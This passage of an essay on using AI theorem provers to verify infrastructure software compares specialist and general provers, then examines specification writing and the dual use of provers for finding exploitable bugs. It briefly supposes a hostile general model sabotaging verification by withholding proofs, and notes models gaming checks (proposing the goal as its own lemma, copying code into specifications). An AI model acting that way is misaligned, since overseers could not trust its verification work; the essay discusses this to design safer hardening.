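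Solvers often get stuck when a proof needs an idea that isn't in the formula, such as an invariant for a loop. The idea has to come from outside the solver, and language models now often supply it. This probably helps explain why the models in that benchmark did much better in Dafny than in Lean, where they had to write much more of the proof themselves.

A prover can also learn without human writing. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning formal mathematics from intrinsic motivation*, gave an untrained network only the axioms of a subject. The network generated its own conjectures, tried to prove them and learned from the results. It improved in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, though these tasks were much simpler than verifying a real program.

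### What specialised provers inherit

Among the strong provers, AlphaProof is the most like a chess program. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, which has 3 billion parameters (numbers set during training). The network reads the current state of a Lean proof, suggests tactics (commands that advance the proof) and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and spends most of its computation on the promising branches. If a tactic splits a goal into parts that need 3 and 7 more steps, AlphaProof counts the larger number, 7, instead of the total, 10. This encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

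AlphaProof was first trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of public code and mathematical writing. It then learned from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which supplied only about 5 million tokens of tactics. Hubert and colleagues call the first stage, which used about 60,000 times as much text, an essential foundation for learning from so few formal proofs. Finally, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove statements on its own and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

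A chess program can practise by playing itself from the same starting position, but a prover needs a supply of problems. For AlphaProof, a specially trained version of Gemini, Google's general model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. This took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof used for practice. Mistranslated statements were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or refute them.

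Gemini also helped with individual problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it proposed hundreds of answers to questions such as "find all functions", and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. For especially hard problems, Gemini helps generate hundreds of thousands of variants, and AlphaProof trains on them for days before finding a proof.

A general model did much of the work of making AlphaProof, but it isn't part of the finished network. Without the variants, and with 12 TPU-hours per problem, AlphaProof proved 39.4% of a held-out set of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. This is good evidence that a fairly small network with no general reading outside mathematics and code can be a strong prover. The network could still be harmful, because it may have learned other things from all that code.

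Li and colleagues relied more heavily on general models. They started with Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and trained it on 281,000 examples of dividing a goal into lemmas and 151,000 of proving a lemma, all written by GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. The resulting model, Goedel-Code-Prover, then practised dividing goals on its own.

It earned a reward for making a goal simpler. In one example, a goal contains 18 logical and programming operators, and two proposed lemmas contain 7 and 8. If we looked only at the harder lemma, the reward would be

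1 − 8/18 ≈ 0.56.

The actual formula uses a smoothed version of the maximum, so both lemmas affect the reward. It gives no reward if the lemmas don't imply the goal or if random tests refute one of them.

This training made a small model better than some much larger ones at dividing goals into lemmas and proving them. On VERINA, a set of 189 verification tasks based on introductory programming exercises, Gemini-3-Flash proved 19.6% when it had to write each proof whole. When GPT-5.2-Pro divided the goals into lemmas and Gemini proved them, the figure rose to 54.4%. Replacing only GPT-5.2-Pro with the specialist raised it to 58.2%, and replacing only Gemini raised it to 59.2%. With the specialist doing both jobs, it reached 68.8%.

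Most of that improvement came from dividing up the problem. The same search procedure raised the score of an ordinary general model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 20.1% to 44.9%. Practice raised the specialist's score by only one to three percentage points over what it had reached by imitation.

Mistral's Leanstral models had specialised training, but their skills are not narrow. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* describes the newer model as part of the company's Mistral Small 4 family, which accepts images as well as text. The model has 119 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion for each token, so it takes little compute to run for its size.

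According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), the model was trained in two settings. In one, it submitted a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. In the other, it edited files and ran shell commands, as a programmer would. Teaching a model to operate a computer is a sensible way to make it better at large proofs, but it defeats much of the purpose of a narrow prover if the aim is that a stolen copy could do little besides prove theorems.

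Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems stated in Lean. It had eight attempts at each problem, and its success depended heavily on how long each attempt could be. It solved 44 problems with 50,000 tokens per attempt, 493 with a million, and 587 with 4 million. Even so, Mistral AI puts the cost at about $4 per problem. It estimates at least $300 per problem for Seed-Prover 1.5, another specialised prover, which solved 580.

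### What a scaffold adds to a general model

Other researchers use a general model without training it themselves. They put it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, splits up its task and runs repeated attempts. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tools for inspecting Lean proofs and searching Lean's libraries. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model, the system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, where the median human score was 2 out of 120.

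Reasoning in ordinary language made a large difference. One of the tools used Gemini 3 Pro to write an informal solution, criticise it and revise it before Claude translated it into Lean. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems with this tool and 4 without it. The last problem required a separate agent to work on one difficult lemma, with a hint from GPT-5.2. It took 34 hours and had a budget of about $1,000.

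Liu and colleagues also noticed that while helping a mathematician formalise one of his papers, the agent sometimes detected false statements and corrected them, which most provers don't do. This is very useful to somebody who is still working out a theory. In hardening, though, people freeze the theorem's statement to prevent exactly this kind of change.

In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 12 Putnam problems. It solved none when it had to write a complete proof in one go, even with 128 attempts at each problem, but it solved all 12 in their scaffold.

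LEAP first prompts the model to write an informal argument and then translate it into Lean, and returns any error messages for correction. If this fails, the model proposes lemmas that would together imply the goal. Lean checks the implication, and then the model reviews whether the lemmas are easier than the goal. LEAP stores each accepted lemma for reuse elsewhere in the proof.

The system solved the hardest Putnam problem in two attempts with the reviewer, but failed in all eight attempts without it. Without the review, the model unfolded a definition, folded it back up, and proposed the original goal as a lemma. Lean accepted this plan because a statement implies itself. A proof checker can reject an invalid argument, but it doesn't test whether a valid step makes progress toward a proof.

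#### Learning from error messages

Kung and colleagues tested a specialist prover, the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, and a general model, Gemini, on 30 olympiad-style problems. With 128 independent attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 3 and Gemini solved 6. When each model instead had one initial attempt per problem and could revise it up to 20 times after reading Lean's errors, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 2 and Gemini solved 11.

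This suggests that some of a general model's advantage comes from following instructions, keeping track of a long task and learning from mistakes. Thirty problems are too few to measure the difference precisely. Specialists may still be able to learn to use errors, since Leanstral 1.5 practised this and kept improving as its attempts got longer. But Leanstral began with much broader abilities than AlphaProof, so its results don't show that a very narrow model could learn the same thing.

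#### Nearly every problem, and then about half

EasyProver, the AWS system built around Fable 5, has the strongest results of the general systems described here. Ganguly and colleagues report that it proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. On software tasks, it proved or refuted all 189 in VERINA and 597 of the 600 in NTP4VC. The NTP4VC tasks are verification conditions, statements that a verification tool generates and somebody has to prove before a program counts as correct.

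The NTP4VC result is especially impressive because earlier models proved very few of the tasks. With eight attempts per task, the general models in an earlier study proved at most 1.67%, and specialised provers proved 2–3%. Neither kind had a scaffold like EasyProver's.

The AWS team then made a harder test from statements about its translated Rust programs. EasyProver proved 1,054 of the 2,000 statements (52.7%), with 30 minutes allowed for each. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since nobody had established that they were all true. But the difficulties came from ordinary features of software. A proof had to show, for example, that no number would overflow and no loop would run forever, even when the mathematical idea behind the program was simple.

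### Comparing the results

| System | Starting model | Training by its builders | Result | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Its own 3-billion-parameter network | Mathematics, code and formal proofs | 56.1% of a held-out part of PutnamBench | 500 TPU-days per problem |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Qwen-3-8B | Dividing goals and proving lemmas | Proved 68.8% of VERINA | 32 runs per task |
| Leanstral | 120 billion parameters, 6 billion active | Lean and proof engineering | 31.9 points on FLTEval | 16 attempts, $290 for the whole test |
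| Leanstral 1.5 | Mistral Small 4 family, 119 billion parameters, 6 billion active | Lean and proof engineering | 587 of 672 on PutnamBench (87.4%) | 8 attempts, about $4 per problem |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, with help from other general models | None | 12 of 12 on Putnam 2025 | About $50 to $1,000 per problem |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 12 of 12 on Putnam 2025, 70% on Lean-IMO-Bench | Two runs per problem |
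| EasyProver | Fable 5 | None | 669 of 672 on PutnamBench (99.6%), 597 of 600 on NTP4VC, 189 of 189 on VERINA | One run |
| EasyProver | Fable 5 | None | 52.7% of 2,000 statements about translated Rust | 30 minutes per statement |

"None" in the third column means only that the people who built the prover didn't train the model. Anthropic and Google may have already trained their general models on plenty of Lean proofs, so the table doesn't show that skill at proving comes from general ability alone. Ganguly and colleagues also can't rule out that Fable 5 saw informal solutions to some of the competition problems in training, though its proofs are valid either way.

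The systems used such different amounts of computing that they can't be put in a single ranking. AlphaProof needed 360,000 times as much computing to raise its score on its Putnam problems from 27.9% to 56.1%, so its score means little without knowing how much computing it used. Goedel-Code-Prover ran long searches, while most of the systems Li and colleagues compared it with made 128 independent attempts. The researchers warn that these comparisons don't hold computing power equal.

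Scores on the same test can also count different things. EasyProver's perfect VERINA score includes refutations, but Goedel-Code-Prover's 68.8% doesn't. Goedel-Code-Prover proved roughly 130 of the 189 tasks, and Li and colleagues' random tests refuted another 23. Counting both, it resolved about 81%, which still leaves the 8-billion-parameter specialist about 19 percentage points behind EasyProver, rather than 31. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that combines general and specialised models, had already resolved 96.8% in 2025.

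Kung and colleagues ran several systems on Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of 60 olympiad-style problems, which allows a closer comparison. Averaged over the benchmark's easier and harder halves, LEAP solved 70%, Aristotle 48% and Goedel-Prover-V2 5%. Numina-Lean-Agent solved 60% with Opus 4.5 as its main model but only 33% when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout. LEAP solved more than twice as many problems with the same Gemini model, so the scaffold made about as much difference as the choice of model. The AWS team made no such comparison for EasyProver.

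A specialist can also sometimes beat a stronger general model because it is cheap enough to be given more attempts. FLTEval tests whether a model can complete real changes to a project that is formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* reported that the general model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 points at a cost of $1,650. Mistral's specialist, the first Leanstral model, scored only 31.9 with sixteen attempts. Version 1.5 scored 43.2 with eight attempts, and Mistral says this cost a seventh as much as Opus. It scored 28.9 with a single attempt, so Opus was probably still better per attempt. These results come from Mistral's tests of its own product.

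### A subject the specialists hadn't seen

A prover for infrastructure would constantly encounter unfamiliar definitions, because every large program has its own data types and functions. Li and colleagues give this as one reason skill at mathematical proofs doesn't transfer directly to code.

Srinivasan and Patawar (*LAMP*, 2026) tested provers on combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of symbols. A typical concept is a border, a shorter sequence that appears at both the beginning and the end of a longer one. Mathlib didn't cover this subject, so they wrote a library of 93 definitions and lemmas and collected 90 theorems for the provers to attempt.

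Specialised provers proved between one and eight of the 90. A general model proved 53 without a scaffold and 87 with Srinivasan and Patawar's scaffold, which put the new library's source code into the model's instructions and let it look up definitions. Srinivasan and Patawar attribute the specialised provers' failure to training that taught them Mathlib's vocabulary but not how to work with a new one.

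This is the most direct evidence here that narrow training can make a prover fragile, and it is more relevant to hardening than another olympiad score. But the test was small, and Srinivasan and Patawar built both the theorems and the winning system. The specialists were also trained mainly for mathematics that uses Mathlib. A specialist could practise on thousands of unfamiliar libraries, so that learning new definitions became part of its narrow skill. Goedel-Code-Prover is a partial step towards this, as its training problems didn't overlap with its test programs.

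The same evidence makes Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars look more reasonable than lc allowed. Leanstral 1.5 trained mainly on mathematics, yet it can find bugs in Rust libraries. Its developers wanted that ability, but the skill of quickly learning the definitions in an unfamiliar program has many other uses, including some they might not want.

### Making a model narrow on purpose

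Most of these researchers wanted a good prover and had no reason to remove its other abilities. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) directly studies how to limit an AI to narrow abilities. Tegmark is also one of the two people who proposed the plan for provably safe systems.

Researchers have tested whether a neural network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. On an artificial task, the network sometimes had to train on a wide range of examples to learn simpler skills first, much as a pupil learns to multiply before doing long division. AlphaProof's training followed a similar order, starting with a great deal of ordinary mathematics and code before moving to a small number of formal proofs. But AlphaProof may not have needed all of that earlier material, since a smaller or more carefully chosen collection might have worked too.

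Researchers have also tried to extract a specialist from a general network. One method, pruning, deletes the parts that the desired skill doesn't seem to use. The skills weren't stored in entirely separate parts, so removing one could damage another. Pruning could still work better than distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The researchers also tried training that pushed the desired skill into the parts they meant to keep and removed unwanted skills. These results are encouraging for people who want narrow AI, but the experiments didn't involve theorem provers, and nobody seems to have made a leading prover this way.

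Training a model on mathematics can improve or weaken its other abilities, depending on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics hadn't improved at other things. The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, also improved in other fields, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities.

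This favours training a narrow prover by imitation rather than practice. Unfortunately, AlphaProof and Leanstral 1.5 both got much of their skill from practice. Goedel-Code-Prover is more hopeful, since it learned nearly everything by imitation, but the models it imitated were general. A model that does badly on a test of some forgotten skill may still recover that skill with a little retraining, so a safety claim would have to cover what a thief could teach the model as well as what it can already do.

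### Is a specialised prover good enough?

The evidence clearly supports the claim that general models now lead at proving. It also shows that provers can be narrow in skill, and SMT solvers are the clearest example. AlphaProof suggests that a narrow prover can do much more than an SMT solver, though nobody has established how narrow AlphaProof is. None of this evidence establishes the claim that would matter most for hardening, that a narrow prover is good enough to do the job.

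One difficulty is that small differences in a prover's success rate add up over a large project. Suppose a controller needs 100 separate proofs. A prover that succeeds 99.5% of the time leaves people an average of 0.5 proofs to finish, while one that succeeds 87% of the time leaves 13. If each success were independent, the first would finish the whole job about 61% of the time, and the second about once in a million. Real projects aren't quite like this, because engineers can try again or rewrite the code to make it easier to prove. But the last few proofs are likely to be the hardest, and people would most want a stronger model for those.

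None of the code benchmarks shows that any prover, narrow or general, can verify a large system by itself. Li and colleagues set tasks that each involve a single procedure, and leave reasoning across procedures for future work. EasyProver's results on the Rust statements show how quickly a near-perfect score can fall as tasks get closer to real code. EasyProver might therefore be too weak to verify a power grid's software, and so might a specialist that matched it on VERINA.

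On the other hand, the software doesn't get harder to verify when general models improve. A water company needs proofs about its own controller, so it doesn't matter whether another prover is better at olympiad problems. If specialists keep improving, they may eventually be able to do everything the company needs. Leanstral 1.5 already solves most Putnam problems for a few dollars each, whereas AlphaProof needed enormous amounts of computing to solve about half of its own set. But a general model will probably be able to do the job first, and the company may not want to wait for a specialist while attackers have access to general models too. ARIA dropped its plan for specialised systems because it expected something similar.

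The company could use more than one kind of prover. During training, Li and colleagues had their small model attempt each lemma first and called on a larger one only when the small one failed. Hardening could work the same way, with SMT solvers and a small specialist doing the routine proofs and a sealed general model receiving only the rest. Every proof would still have to pass the checker. If the solvers and the specialist handled 87 of the 100 proofs in the example, the general model would receive 13 theorems instead of 100, and a hostile one would have far fewer chances to influence the result by choosing which proofs to withhold.

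## How much understanding does writing specifications take?

Even a perfect prover is useful only if somebody gives it the right statements to prove. Some specifications are nearly the same for every program, so an ordinary tool could write them. Others depend on what particular people want, which they may never have written down. The table orders specifications by how much the person writing them has to know, using a water company as the example.

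| Kind of specification | Example at a water company | What its author has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Properties wanted of every program | The pump controller never crashes or writes outside its memory | The programming language, and how large the inputs can get |
| Equivalence to existing code | The new controller gives the same commands as the old one | Both programming languages, and what counts as "the same" |
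| Conformity to a written standard | The controller follows a published protocol for talking to valves | What the authors of the standard meant |
| A security policy for one organisation | Only engineers on duty can change the chlorine dose | Who does which job, and what happens in an emergency |
| What users actually want | The town gets safe water without needless interruptions | Wishes that nobody may have put into words |

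### Properties wanted of every program

Ganguly and colleagues made their harder test for EasyProver with a pipeline called AEGIS, in which an AI agent writes the theorems. Some of these claim only that a program always finishes and never crashes. For a program that sorts lists, the agent's theorem amounts to this:

for every list of 1 to 50,000 numbers, the program returns a result.

The theorem doesn't even require the result to be in order. A simple tool could write this kind of theorem for any function by filling in the function's name and the type of its input. Only the limit of 50,000 on the list's length needs outside knowledge. The limit is there because the program adds up positions in the list, and those sums could overflow if the list were very long. The agent took the limit from the description of the exercise. At a water company, an engineer could say how many readings a controller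 will ever receive, or programmers could add a check that rejects lists over a set length.

Here the specification is easier to write than to prove. The sorting program's 66 lines of Rust become 328 lines of Lean with eight loops, and EasyProver failed to prove the theorem within its 30-minute limit. A narrowly skilled system could clearly write such specifications, which are worth having because many attacks exploit memory errors.

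They do permit useless programs. Another AEGIS theorem, about a program that sorts the numbers in even and odd positions separately, states only that the program succeeds and that its output is as long as its input. A program that returned the list unchanged would satisfy it.

### Equivalence to existing code

If a company already has a program that works, a tool can derive the specification from it. Theorem Labs did this in *lf-lean*, the textbook translation described earlier. A generator reads each Rocq statement and writes a theorem that any valid Lean translation must satisfy. An AI agent writes the translation, and another tool converts it back into Rocq. The agent must then prove that this version is equivalent to the original. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions.

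AI agents completed 1,237 of the 1,276 statements (97%) without human help. Six very hard statements among the remaining 39 held up the rest. A person spent about 15 hours solving those six, and the agents then finished the other 33.

People had to think hard about what "equivalent" means, though they didn't have to write 1,276 specifications. Under the usual definition, two types of data are equivalent if one can convert each into the other and back without losing anything. This is far too loose for theorems because it makes all true statements equivalent, so "1 = 1" would count as a valid translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem Labs therefore required the parts of a statement to correspond as well as the whole. The grader also had to stop agents from introducing contradictions. If a source file assumes that real numbers exist without defining them, an agent could define them as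 an empty set. This would make the file's assumptions contradict each other, and the agent could then prove any translation correct.

Theorem Labs argues that once people have reviewed a generator, it can cover any number of programs, and that the same approach would work for speeding up or reorganising code. This is a company's account of its own product, tested on a textbook. The agents were also general models, so the result doesn't show that a narrow AI could do the proving. But the generator that wrote the specifications was an ordinary program with no general ability.

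A new program that is equivalent to the old one keeps its mistakes. An exact replacement for the absolute-value function would have to return −2,147,483,648 when given −2,147,483,648. A company that wants to remove memory errors could instead require the new program to match the old one whenever the old one runs without such an error. A tool could write that rule too, but it couldn't tell that a secret password left in the old code by a careless programmer should also be removed.

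### Conformity to a written standard

Turning a standard into a specification requires understanding prose. Much of the evidence on whether AI can do this comes from short programming exercises, whose descriptions are like miniature standards.

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 such exercises, each with a description and a human-written reference specification. An AI must first write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on these tasks. Its audit found flaws in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

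In 48 of the 80, the author had made a mistake in expressing the idea in Lean. The commonest was to write "and" where "if" belonged. Suppose a function has to work only for positive numbers. The specification should be

x > 0 → the output is correct,

but some authors wrote the equivalent of

x > 0 ∧ the output is correct.

The second version requires every input to be positive, which no program can ensure. Another 21 reference specifications misinterpreted the description.

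Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24. The proofs were valid, but they didn't show that the programs matched the descriptions. So the always-zero problem also occurred in specifications that experts had written for publication.

The agents' own specifications seem to have been better. Over several runs, Claude wrote one judged to be a reasonable reading of the description for 159 of the 161 exercises. The agents themselves made these judgements, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's. Claude could prove a specification equivalent to the reference for only 67 exercises. Some of the difference came from flawed references, but 13 sound ones never matched because the description allowed more than one reading. Most of the disagreements were over which inputs the function should accept. Asking Claude to list every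 reasonable reading barely helped, since only 15 of its 290 candidates matched a reference. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better, because the description may not contain the information needed to choose between readings.

#### When the code misleads the author

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave three models the description of an exercise and a program that might be wrong, and asked for a specification to check the program against. If the program is faulty, a good specification should make verification fail. The models wrote specifications that the researchers could classify as faithful to the description for only 24–26% of the 903 faulty programs.

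Across all three models, the verifier accepted a faulty program 185 times out of 2,709. In 111 of those cases, the specification described what the program did instead of what it should have done, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the mistake.

The models had less chance to do well here than in the CLEVER audit. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, and most of the tests allowed only one attempt. The agents working on CLEVER could use Lean's tools and try again. They also wrote their specifications without seeing any program, so faulty code could not mislead them. The low score may be partly due to how the specifications were measured, since 303 of GPT-5.5's could not be classified and some of those may be good.

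When the model had to work out what the description requires before considering the code, that step alone raised the number of faithful specifications only slightly, from 676 to 680. Letting the model revise its work with feedback from the verifier and an AI judge raised the number to 799, or 29.5%.

A specification can be easier to prove when it is copied from correct code. One exercise defines a diamond of square cells, which grows at each step by adding every neighbouring cell, and asks how many cells it has after n steps. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. A specification copied from the program used the same formula, so the verifier accepted it at once. When the model was also given the exercise's description, it defined the diamond step by step. This specification was probably more faithful, but the verifier couldn't prove that it agreed with the program's formula. Rewarding an AI for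 specifications that pass verification may therefore teach it to copy the code.

#### Low scores and weak provers

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications on examples of right and wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 of 164 exercises, or 28%. Gemini also did the proving, and it often failed to confirm examples that were true, so the score reflects its proving more than its specifications. Experts had written specifications for the same 164 exercises, and only 50 of those passed the part of the test that used right outputs.

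*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications each in TLA+, a language for describing systems such as communication protocols. These systems are closer to infrastructure than programming exercises are. With the one prompting method that worked, 56 of the 650 attempts (8.6%) passed an automatic check of the system's possible states. Passing doesn't show that the specification matches its description.

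### Security policies and users' wishes

Once a security policy is written as exact rules, a narrow program can check it. Galois says SMT solvers run a billion times a day as part of the security controls on Amazon's S3 storage service. For instance, a solver can work out whether any combination of rules would let a stranger read a private file.

A solver can't decide who should have access. Suppose the water company's policy allows only engineers on duty to change the chlorine dose. If the water is contaminated at night, the best person to fix it may be an off-duty engineer. Whether to allow an exception depends on how the company works and whom it trusts. A narrow tool could give managers a form with blanks for the role, action and conditions, then turn their answers into rules and show what those rules permit. This keeps the AI narrow because people supply the understanding. An AI that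 wrote the policy itself would have to read the company's documents, question its staff and notice when their answers conflicted.

Users' wishes are even harder to specify, because people often don't know what they want until they see what they asked for. A specification for safe water also requires a model of the treatment plant, and modeling the plant is itself difficult.

Misunderstandings at this level can take a long time to fix. When the engineer at Galois had Claude Code translate an old research paper into Lean, the agent occasionally made a conceptual mistake that Lean didn't reject. It then wrote the mistake into its comments on the code and relied on those comments later. These errors were rare, but untangling them took so long that the engineer thought the project was slower than doing it by hand. The engineer had helped write the paper, and so could at least recognise that something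 was wrong. At a water company, the only people who could do so might be operators who have never seen Lean.

### Checking a specification without trusting its author

AEGIS checks its specifications as it produces them. The agent that writes them receives the exercise, the translated program and several example inputs and outputs. Ganguly and colleagues ask it for different kinds of claim, for example that the output is correct, that the output stays within certain limits, or that two related inputs give related outputs. They also ask for some false claims. The pipeline discards duplicates and trivial statements, and a random-testing tool can look for counterexamples before EasyProver tries to prove or refute the rest. This process produced 11,533 candidate specifications.

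EasyProver proved about half of its sample and refuted none, but we can't infer from this how often the agent wrote a false claim when it was trying to write a true one. The sample excluded claims that random testing had already refuted, and some of the unresolved claims may be false too. A proved claim may still not be the one people wanted, because it can correctly describe a faulty program.

**Tests** compare a specification with examples that people trust. One exercise that Yang and colleagues used asks for a program that sorts only the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. For the list [5, 1, 9, 2], the right answer is [2, 1, 9, 5]. A complete specification has three clauses:

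1. The output contains the same numbers as the input, in some order.
2. The numbers at all other positions stay where they were.
3. The numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on never decrease.

Suppose the author forgets the first clause. The specification still accepts every right answer, but it also accepts wrong ones such as [0, 1, 9, 0]. Testing can reveal the gap only if somebody tries one of those wrong answers.

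Yang and colleagues produced wrong answers automatically by making small changes, or mutations, to correct programs, and collected ten wrong outputs for each exercise. A mutation reveals a missing clause only if the remaining clauses accept the wrong output. If the mutated program sorts the numbers in descending order, for example, the third clause rejects the output, and the missing first clause goes unnoticed.

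In their results, every specification that accepted all the right answers also rejected all the wrong ones. They take this as a sign that specifications of simple programs are rarely too loose. It could also mean that ten wrong answers were too few. Automatic testing missed many flawed specifications in CLEVER, where an earlier study flagged 18 and the audit found 80.

**Proofs of consequences** let people test a specification by checking what follows from it. For the sorting exercise, they might use a prover to check whether the specification guarantees that running the program twice always gives the same result as running it once. If the prover refutes a consequence that everyone expected, the specification has a gap. AEGIS includes similar claims that a person can judge without knowing how the program works, such as the claim that reversing a list leaves a program's answer unchanged.

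Trying to write a program for a specification is another useful check. If no program can satisfy it, the specification is contradictory, and comparing it with a second specification may not reveal this. CLEVER counts two specifications P and Q as equivalent if

∀f, (∀x, P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x, Q(f, x)),

meaning that every program f which satisfies one for all inputs x also satisfies the other. If no program can satisfy either, both sides are always false and the formula is true, however different P and Q are. Claude proved two such empty equivalences.

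**Human review** is the only one of these checks that can compare the specification with what people wanted, but the CLEVER audit shows how much reviewers can miss. Other AI systems can help them. Between them, GPT-5.4 and Kimi also found fault with 77 of the 81 exercises in which Claude's runs had revealed a flawed reference or supporting definition. When an AI reports a gap, people can check the example it gives instead of trusting it, but a report of no gaps proves little.

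### Does review become the bottleneck?

If AI writes thousands of specifications, people may not have time to read them. One person spending five minutes on each of the 11,533 AEGIS candidates would need about 24 working weeks, and five minutes is hardly enough to catch a subtle mistake.

Supporters can reply that a short specification can cover long code. The three clauses of the sorting exercise apply to every program that solves it, however complicated. The longest AEGIS proof file that Ganguly and colleagues describe has 1,167 lines, and the main theorem and its own proof take up only the last 38. A reviewer can skip the supporting lemmas but must still read the definitions that the theorem uses. Theorem Labs went further and replaced the review of 1,276 separate specifications with the review of one generator.

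This reply depends on the definitions being few and simple. At Galois, Claude wrote over 1,500 lines of definitions, all of which somebody would have to audit. The engineer would have liked a small core of obviously correct definitions, but suspected that most projects couldn't have one. So the reply is strong for memory safety and equivalence, where one definition serves many programs, but much weaker for companies' own policies, which differ from one company to the next.

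### Where general ability becomes necessary

An AI that writes specifications without human help starts to need general ability when it has to work from written standards. Tools with no understanding of the world can already write the specifications for memory safety and equivalence. A small model trained only to turn technical English into Lean might handle a very clear standard, but choosing between two reasonable readings of a standard requires some idea of what its writers were trying to achieve.

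But hardening doesn't require the AI to write these specifications. A protocol is the same for every company that uses it, so experts can formalise it once and share the result. The experts who worked with Yang and colleagues wrote and cross-checked their 164 small specifications in several person-weeks. Outside experts can't do the same for a company's security policy, because only its staff have the necessary knowledge. A general model would save the most work here. A water company that refuses to use one could still remove memory errors and replace old code safely, but its engineers would have to write the company's own rules.

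## Does an AI that can harden systems also know how to attack them?

A general model that can write the water company's rules may also be able to break into its computers. Even a model that only proves theorems carries some of this risk, because searching for a proof that software is safe is closely related to searching for a bug.

### One search with two uses

If a program C doesn't meet its contract, with precondition P and postcondition Q, then

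∃x, P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x, C(x)),

meaning that some permitted input x makes the program break its own rule. The defender hopes that no such input exists and the attacker hopes to find one, so a prover that can settle the question either way is useful to both.

To look for bugs in open-source code, Mistral AI used a tool called Aeneas to translate Rust programs into Lean, then had Leanstral 1.5 infer from the code which properties the programmers intended. Leanstral made four attempts to prove each property and, if they all failed, up to four attempts to prove the opposite. It flagged 47 violated properties, but only 11 pointed to real bugs, five of them new. In most of the other 36 cases, the model had probably inferred the wrong intent.

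The integer library shows how precise a refutation can be. It stores positive and negative whole numbers as non-negative ones by alternating between them, so that 0, −1, 1 and −2 become 0, 1, 2 and 3. The usual formula for reversing this turns an odd number v into −(v + 1)/2. The largest 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1, should therefore become −2^63. But v + 1 doesn't fit in 64 bits, so it wraps round to 0, and the formula gives 0. Mistral AI says the overflow crashes the program in debug mode and silently corrupts data in release mode. It also says testing would typically miss this case, though a tester who tried the largest number would catch it.

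A mediocre prover may help attackers more than defenders. Defenders have to prove every claim that matters to harden a program, but an attacker may need to refute only one. Leanstral, for example, found the bad input without having to verify the whole library. However, defenders can run the same search first, with source code that an outsider may not have.

### From a bug to a break-in

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that showing a bug exists doesn't show that anyone can do harm with it. An attacker usually has to turn the bug into a more useful ability, such as writing to a chosen part of memory, then get past the protections around the program and run their own code. Even then, they may control only one program on one machine. To reach a water company's pumps, they would still have to move through its network.

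Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much models can differ at these stages. The table compares Mythos 5, tested without safeguards, with two earlier models.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Making open-source software crash through a memory error | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
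| Gaining the ability to write to that software's memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Turning known Firefox crashes into a full exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 reproduced known flaws almost as often as Mythos 5, but produced a full Firefox exploit only a tenth as often. The tasks used different software, and the Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so the results don't measure successive stages of one attack. Still, they suggest that a model can be good at finding bugs without being good at exploiting them, which is encouraging for people who want a narrow prover.

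A prover trained only on formal tasks would get little practice at developing exploits. In the Lean programs that Ganguly and colleagues produced with Aeneas, an operation that overflows or reads past the end of a list returns an explicit failure. The prover has to show that this failure can't happen or find an input that causes it. Someone developing an exploit for a memory error starts roughly with such an input. They then need to know what the real machine will do next, which depends on details of its memory that the Lean version leaves out.

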